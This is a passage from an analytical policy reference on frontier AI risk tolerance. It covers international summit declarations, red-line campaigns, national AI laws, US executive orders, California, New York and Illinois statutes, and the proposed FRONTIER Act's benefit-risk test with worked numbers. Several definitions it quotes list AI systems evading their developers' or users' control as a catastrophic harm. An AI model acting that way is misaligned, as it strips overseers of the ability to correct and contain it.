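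Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", but the British government did not propose a threshold of its own.

A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, nearly ninety countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the text, which is mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth. Its section on security endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "risk" appears nowhere in the declaration. Companies also made new promises in New Delhi,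 but Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes these as promises to share evidence on how people use AI and to improve tests in languages that developers neglect.

Later summit declarations gained signatories as they dropped the subject of thresholds. Governments can more easily endorse a declaration that doesn't commit them to a limit. The wish to include China does not fully explain the change, because China had already signed the Paris statement when the United States and United Kingdom refused to. As of early December 2026, the governments that signed in Seoul had published no common threshold, either for severe risk before safeguards or for acceptable risk after them.

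### Red lines instead of probabilities

While the summits moved on, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It endorses no specific line, but its examples include bans on AI systems deciding to launch nuclear weapons and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

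A red line appears to avoid the problem of choosing a probability, because the permitted amount is zero. This works for some uses. A government can order its military never to delegate a nuclear launch to an AI system, and inspectors could in principle check the chain of command. Nobody has to estimate how likely delegation would be to cause a war. The campaign also argues, plausibly, that rival governments can agree on a few outright prohibitions more easily than on anything else.

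A prohibition works less well when it concerns what a model might help someone do. In March 2024, an international group of scientists, including Chinese ones, proposed that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. A model that explains virology well to students increases that ability a little. To apply the prohibition, someone has to decide how large an increase is substantial and how confident a developer must be in ruling it out, which are again questions about severity and probability. At the OECD's November 2024 meeting, one expert objected that bans could also restrict useful applications.

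Governments have not agreed on red lines either, and the campaign's deadline is weeks away. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for them (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A binding international limit looks unlikely soon because the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, is opposed.

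At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. These would help governments estimate risk, but he did not propose how much risk they should accept.

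### National laws and strategies

Countries could still have set limits at home. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, is optimistic. It argues that governments are converging on the same four dangers (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control) and on roughly 10^26 operations of training computation as the point where extra scrutiny should start. That may well be right, but governments can agree on which harms to worry about and which models to examine without deciding how much risk a model is allowed to pose after it has been examined.

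South Korea is the clearest example because it has a binding law, the AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act and its decree require developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Officials identify these systems by computation (about 10^26 operations), capability and impact on society. The ministry can order a developer to correct violations and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it refuses. But neither the Act nor the decree sets a level that the risk must stay below, so an official who receives a report estimating a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe would have no figure in the law to compare it with.

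Other governments have written less about frontier models, or have regulated particular uses of AI. The table compares their texts, including two bills:

| Text | Stated harm | Probability | Proxy for risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Framework Act and decree | Risks in general, no minimum size | None | About 10^26 operations, with capability and impact | Duty to assess, reduce and report; corrective orders and fines |
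| Japan: AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Crime, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and other harm to the public | None | None | Government guidance, no penalties |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Several kinds, including loss of control | None | None | Existing laws and voluntary measures |
| Brazil: bill passed by the Senate, 2024 | "Excessive risk" | None | Listed uses | Ban on those uses |
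| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed 2025 | Serious physical or psychological harm to an individual, among others | "Likely" | None for this offence | Prosecution after the harm |

Japan's Act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it contains no penalties. The basic plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025 aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, but it sets no limit on catastrophic risk.

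India's guidelines come closer to stating an attitude to risk by favoring innovation over caution, other things being equal. They also recommend a risk framework suited to India and based on evidence of actual harm. This is sensible for fraud or discrimination, which happen often enough for officials to count cases. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, the evidence would arrive too late to help, so a government following the guidelines literally would have little reason to act on the largest risks beforehand.

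Singapore has contributed mainly through research. The OECD notes that the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that scientists agreed on there in 2025, stresses the importance of technical "red lines" or "risk thresholds". It leaves governments to decide how much risk to tolerate. In the United Arab Emirates, G42, an AI company that signed the Seoul commitments, has published a framework with thresholds. The framework increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities grow, but it is a developer's policy, like those of the other signatories, and is little evidence of what the Emirati government would accept.

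Canada's bill is the only one in the table that includes any probability, but "likely" is a poor standard for catastrophic risk. The bill would have made it a crime to release an AI system while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred. Suppose a developer released a model that it believed had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths. Few courts would call that likely, so the release would probably have been lawful under this provision even if the deaths followed. Releasing a model with a 90% chance of seriously injuring one person would more clearly have been a crime, although the expected number of people harmed is about a thousand times smaller. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

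## US executive policy: speed as the goal, testing by consent

Because most frontier AI developers are American, people everywhere bear much of the risk that the US government tolerates. Federal policy on frontier AI has come mainly through executive orders. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can bind a private company only where existing law gives the president that power.

### Before 2025

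Official American guidance on AI does use the term "risk tolerance". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework asks organizations to determine and document their tolerance, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Two developers could therefore both follow it even if one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a pandemic and the other accepted only a 1 in a million chance.

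NIST explains that risk tolerance depends on context, and that laws, regulators and industry norms may influence it. This is reasonable for a bank, whose regulators already have views on acceptable losses, but there was no official limit on catastrophic risk from frontier AI for developers to follow. The framework advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. Since some catastrophic risk is always present, a developer still has to decide how much risk justifies stopping.

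President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was more specific about the harm. It listed the dangers that a model could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. The order gave no acceptable probability for any of these dangers, and it did not require developers to hold back a model, whatever the tests showed.

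### Three documents about speed

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this goal, and the president's advisers had 180 days to write a plan. The order does not mention catastrophic harm. Its goal is also awkward to combine with a limit on risk, because a country can always get further ahead.

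Vice President JD Vance took the same position at the Paris summit that February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

The plan, America's AI Action Plan, followed in July 2025. It contains nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead abroad, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). It calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, but also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for such risks. It also recommends screening people who order synthetic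 DNA and funding research on how to control AI systems. These provisions may be why some AI safety advocates gave many of its recommendations qualified support, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported.

The Action Plan does not specify what officials should do with the results of an evaluation. If CAISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials would have no risk threshold in the plan for deciding whether to object. The plan calls for NIST to revise its Risk Management Framework, but only to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

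In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The draft was to spare some kinds of state law, including those on child safety. The order did not list laws on catastrophic risk among these exceptions, although California had just passed one.

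### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations. The administration became more interested in testing, and in early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from pursuing speed without guardrails.

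Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21, but rejected it hours beforehand. The LessWrong commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says he considered it too regulatory. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former "AI czar", raised concerns.

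On June 2, Trump signed a version that BGR calls "scaled-back" and that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. Both descriptions are fair because the changes were few but substantial. The period for government access fell from 90 days to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and Just Security notes that the final text added a clause disclaiming any mandate.

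Under the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
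3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order has no step for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. It also states that nothing in this process authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Companies face no penalties for staying out. However, in a law firm's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. They see the scheme as continuing the approach of 2023, when the Biden White House got developers to promise voluntarily to test models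 before release.

The scheme can reduce risk without setting a limit on how much is acceptable. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If hospitals, banks and software companies use the model to repair 800 of them before its public release, attackers who later get the model have only 200 left to exploit, but the scheme doesn't require anyone to judge whether 200 is few enough. The order seems designed to allow these early repairs, since much of the rest of it covers repairing government systems and distributing patches.

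The threshold for a covered frontier model is what this reference calls a capability threshold, and it determines which models the government examines. It is narrow, since a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone make a biological virus would fall outside it, even though the Action Plan had listed biological weapons among the main dangers a year earlier. Because the threshold is classified, the public cannot know how dangerous a model must be before officials examine it.

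### What happened when officials were worried

The order does not cover what officials should do if they find a serious danger, but the government's actions soon afterward partly showed how they might respond. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. In practice, the controls removed the public's access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

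Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners. On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of the administration, concludes that the United States now in effect has a licensing system. It argues that OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary because the government had just pulled a competitor's product from the market. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives. The order disclaims any power to license models, but it leaves intact the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which comes from a separate law.

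If officials find a serious danger, they can ask the developer to wait, and they may be able to use another law if it refuses. They have published no rule for when they would do either.

The government has also changed who does the testing. CAISI used to share information about models' capabilities with the public, but a directive in June weakened it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The experts the OECD convened in 2024 wanted to keep the estimate of a risk separate from the decision to accept it, which is harder when the testers report to officials who want the model released.

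### A framework that few people can read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework, so outside observers had expected to read it. On August 4 Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. In mid-October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

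The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, because it depends on developers' cooperation. That reason applies to Chinese developers, but American companies publish open models too. Developers cannot recall open models after release, so the framework omits the releases for which a check beforehand matters most.

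On September 29 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The same day, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit can show whether a company is keeping to its own limit on risk, so a company that sets its limit at 1 in 100 will pass as long as it stays below that.

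### The argument about pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier development, though he opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

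These proposals would give officials a clear legal power that they now lack, and would apply it to training as well as release. They would also make it harder for officials to avoid stating how much risk they accept, because an official who blocked a training run would have to explain to the developer, and probably to a court, why that run was too risky when the previous one was not.

The best-known reply came from Sacks, who is no longer AI czar but still advises the president. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He thought AI developers should be held accountable through product liability rather than government approvals. Axios reported in December that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the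 rules would serve the companies that asked for them. The suspicion is reasonable, since large developers can afford compliance costs that might stop a smaller competitor.

Liability also implies a risk tolerance. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, so in effect the company carries out its own balancing test. This works for ordinary accidents but fails for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would turn down a $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely, even though the safeguard would spare society $10 billion in expected harm.

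Trump has become more enthusiastic about AI. On September 21 he dismissed warnings of catastrophe and said robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). In November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

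The administration's usual reason for speed is competition with China. That reason would be weaker if the two countries could agree to restrain themselves, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has announced a US-China protocol on AI. But they could agree to share information or keep models away from terrorists without setting a common limit on risk, just as countries agreed to the Seoul statement without one.

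### Inferring a tolerance from decisions

If a government does not state its tolerance for risk, outsiders can try to infer it from what the government allows. Suppose officials privately estimate that fully releasing a model would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage, and that a limited preview would add 1 in 50,000. If they allow the preview but not the full release, their tolerance for that harm lies between the two figures. Further decisions could narrow the range.

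The method needs the officials' estimates, and it assumes that they based their decisions on risk and could have decided otherwise. For GPT-5.6, only the decisions are public. Officials wanted a limited preview on June 26 and accepted a broad launch on July 8. Early users may have repaired enough software in those twelve days to bring the risk below a fixed limit. Further tests may have shown that the model had never been as dangerous as officials thought. Or the risk may have stayed the same and officials became willing to accept more of it. The first two explanations are consistent with a strict tolerance, while the third suggests a flexible one.

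By cutting the period from 90 days to 30, Trump implied that moving sixty days faster was worth more than preventing whatever harm sixty more days of testing would prevent. Without an estimate of either value, nobody can work out from this choice what probability of catastrophe he considered acceptable.

The documents and decisions can still help to choose between three readings of the government's silence.

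The US government appears to have some limit on the risk it will accept, because otherwise it would have had no reason to delay GPT-5.6. Its stated policy doesn't include one. Trump has promised to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", and neither of his 2025 orders on dominance and state laws makes an exception for catastrophe. The controls on Anthropic's models are weaker evidence of a limit, because officials may have objected to foreigners having the models rather than to the risk. But OpenAI's preview excluded most Americans too, which is hard to explain unless officials thought a full release was too dangerous at the time.

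**Officials may think the risk is small.** This fits Trump's remarks about robots and could explain why the June order doesn't mention loss of control, but it doesn't fit what the administration has written about misuse. The Action Plan predicted new near-term dangers from cyberattacks and weapons, and the June order put an intelligence agency in charge of testing for one of them. The administration may well consider a robot uprising fanciful but take cyberattacks seriously. Even so, calling a risk small doesn't set a tolerance unless someone also says how large the risk would have to become before the policy changed.

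The reading that fits best is that officials have not decided how much risk is acceptable. The president rejected an order and signed a similar one twelve days later. His administration disclaimed licensing on June 2, forced two models off the market on June 12, and by July was approving a launch. Officials seem to regard some risks as unacceptable but decide which ones case by case, with speed as the default.

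The unpublished framework or classified guidance may contain a limit. A secret limit might restrain officials, but it would do little for anyone else, because nobody outside the government and a few AI companies could object to it. Companies and expert advisers could object to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals because the commission had published them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for strengthening the June order, makes a similar complaint about the evidence for safety, objecting to the acceptance of high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith".

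## US law: how large a catastrophe counts, and which benefits may outweigh it

American legislators have been more precise than the White House about how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. A law that creates duties about catastrophic risk has to define the term, while officials can delay a model without defining the harm they fear. But legislators have been no more precise about what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

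### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, describe a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have done one of the following:

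- given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The British limit for industrial sites is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. California's definition uses nearly the same threshold, counting serious injuries as well as deaths, but doesn't set a maximum probability.

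The closest the definition comes to a probability is "foreseeable and material", and the law's definitions explain neither word. A developer might argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't material. A regulator might answer that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is a thousand expected deaths. A court may never have to decide between them, because the definition only determines what developers must assess, describe in their safety frameworks and report. It doesn't limit how much risk they may take. A large developer could publish an estimate that its model has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing more than 50 people, follow its own framework, and release the model without breaking this law.

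The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition further. If a model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, the $2 billion loss would count only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

SB 53 sets the baseline more carefully. It leaves out information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount help that could be found in a textbook, but not help that a rival's model already gives. This prevents the gradual increase in risk that comes from using existing models as the baseline.

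New York's legislature originally went further than California's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which set a criterion for acceptable risk, though a vague one. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), whereas California allows 15 days.

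Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties let a state punish a developer that hides a risk or ignores its own framework, but they don't help much against one that openly accepts a very large risk.

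### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the government would have licensed independent verification organizations to assess large developers and judge whether their frameworks achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

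That phrase remains in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the same two members introduced with four colleagues on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill keeps the verification organizations but has a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license them. It also limits their assessments to "very large" developers, which over the past three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The draft had covered any developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

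The bill would override fewer kinds of state law than the draft, but permanently. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill also drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's best-thought-out provision. This weakens a law that depends on estimates of risk, since employees are most likely to know if a developer's private estimate is worse than its published one.

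Advocacy groups had mixed reactions. ARI titled its 2026 response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan called the bill "the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced" and welcomed the support of Public Knowledge, which had criticized the draft.

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In late August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still seeking a committee session in September. He also wanted to add language about containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's office published *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push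 for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) on September 16. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Who would apply the balancing test

The FRONTIER Act treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53, but it adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available". The new wording might reopen the gap that SB 53 closed, because a developer could argue that help from a rival's model is publicly available.

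The test would work like this:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary writes rules for licensing verification organizations, after public comment.
2. An organization that wants a license submits a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The Under Secretary can approve it only after finding that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
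3. Each very large developer hires a licensed organization and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. The organization reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. It lists any deficiencies and recommends corrections.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The organization then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
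6. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Letting organizations propose their own metrics is reasonable while the science is immature. A method that Congress wrote into law in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028, and the bill requires each plan to explain how the organization will keep its methods current. But two organizations could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the developer, which chooses the organization it hires, would have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

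The threat of losing a license is supposed to counter this. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified turn out not to meet the test. The organization can keep its license by showing that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer didn't carry it out. This gives organizations a good reason to report problems. It is less clear how anyone would discover a wrong verdict. A model with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe will probably not cause one, and if it does, the organization that passed it can reply that 4% was acceptable and the world was unlucky. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check the findings, which seems a better safeguard than waiting for a disaster.

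The bill does not explicitly require a developer to pass the test or make the recommended corrections. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day if a developer denies the organization access, misses a report or misrepresents its response. But a developer that fails the test could reply that it intends to do very little, and the result would be an unfavorable opinion sent to the Under Secretary and a critical report on the company's own website. The Under Secretary's rules might fill this gap, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for verification organizations and may not apply to developers.

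The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and could conceivably use them to impose a numerical limit. This seems unlikely, because Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow. The bill would require developers to state the "risk thresholds" they use, but these are capability thresholds that the developers choose.

### When a catastrophe is imminent

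Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If a verification organization found that a model failed the balancing test in a way that posed such a risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

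A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. It then has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

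This explains much more fully than the state laws do what happens when a risk is too high. But "imminent" is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk, so a model that poses one today arguably poses an imminent one. On that reading, the Secretary could stop a large share of frontier models. A court would probably also require some urgency, but neither reading specifies a probability.

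This definition does not include benefits. A model could therefore pass the balancing test because its enormous benefits outweigh a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, but that same chance could still justify an emergency order.

These orders would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the administration couldn't have used export controls against Anthropic's models on that ground, though it might have cited a different one. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with redactions, and the reasons for them. After a few orders, outsiders could infer how much risk the government tolerates far more reliably than they can from its unexplained decisions about GPT-5.6.

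An order would do less about a model whose weights are already public. It binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights months earlier.

### How much risk the test allows

The bill doesn't prescribe a calculation, but the standard economic method shows roughly what the balancing test would allow. Suppose a verification organization expects a new model to bring $500 billion in benefits. To compare this with deaths, it could use the value US agencies use when they evaluate safety rules, which is roughly $13 million for each expected death prevented. The figure is based on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, or what extra wages they will accept to take one. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one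 expected death.

The benefits outweigh the risk as long as:

expected deaths × $13 million < $500 billion

This allows about 38,000 expected deaths. If the only danger is an event that would kill a million people, its probability can be nearly 4%. The answer changes in proportion to the benefits:

| Anticipated benefits | Expected deaths allowed | Highest chance of an event killing 1 million | Highest chance of an event killing all 8 billion people |
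|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 770 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 10 million |
| $500 billion | 38,000 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 210,000 |
| $5 trillion | 380,000 | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 21,000 |
| $13 trillion | 1 million | Certainty | 1 in 8,000 |

No official would knowingly approve a model that was certain to kill a million people, as in the last row, but the test has no upper limit that would rule it out, such as the British limit on individual risk. The British criterion for accidents that kill many people, extended in the simplest way to a million deaths, would allow a risk of 1 in 100 million a year at each site. 1 in 26 is nearly four million times higher, though the comparison is crude because nobody designed the criterion for accidents of that size.

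When the benefits are very large, the bill's minimum for a catastrophe hardly matters. Benefits of $500 billion would outweigh more than 700 disasters that each killed 51 people, even if those disasters were certain to happen.

The bill requires an organization to consider magnitude without specifying how, so a cautious one could weigh large disasters more heavily. It could, for example, raise the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, an exponent that Congress never discussed but that appears in the 1980 draft of the US nuclear safety goals. A million deaths would then count as about 16 million, and the highest acceptable chance would fall from 1 in 26 to about 1 in 400.

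The test is also easier to pass than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the same model carries $100 billion in expected harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce this to $10 billion. An economist would recommend the safeguard because it prevents $90 billion in harm for $1 billion, and the ALARP duty would require it. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable once benefits outweigh risk, and this model's benefits exceed its expected harm by $400 billion even without the safeguard. A verification organization might still recommend the safeguard, but the model would already meet the standard.

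The bill applies the test to each model separately, so risks can add up. If ten models each carried an independent 3.8% chance of killing a million people, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about a third.

### Whose benefits, and whose deaths

The result depends mostly on the estimate of benefits, which the bill barely discusses. An organization's plan has to describe how it will assess a developer's safeguards, governance and monitoring, but doesn't have to cover how it will measure benefits. The organization's reports don't have to include a figure for benefits or a probability of catastrophe, so it could certify that the benefits outweigh the risk without publishing an estimate of either.

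The developer will usually know the most about its own product and has a strong incentive to be optimistic about it. It could also choose a comparison that makes the benefits look larger. If an existing model already provides $480 billion of the $500 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $20 billion, and the highest acceptable chance of killing a million people falls from 1 in 26 to 1 in 650. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use. It also doesn't specify the period over which to count benefits and risks, so an organization might compare ten years of benefits with one year of risk.

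Another problem with the test is that it adds up gains and losses no matter who receives them. Most of the money might go to the developer's shareholders and customers, while a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model, had no say in its release, and couldn't refuse to be exposed. US regulators also approve drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks, but the patient who runs the risk stands to gain and can refuse the treatment.

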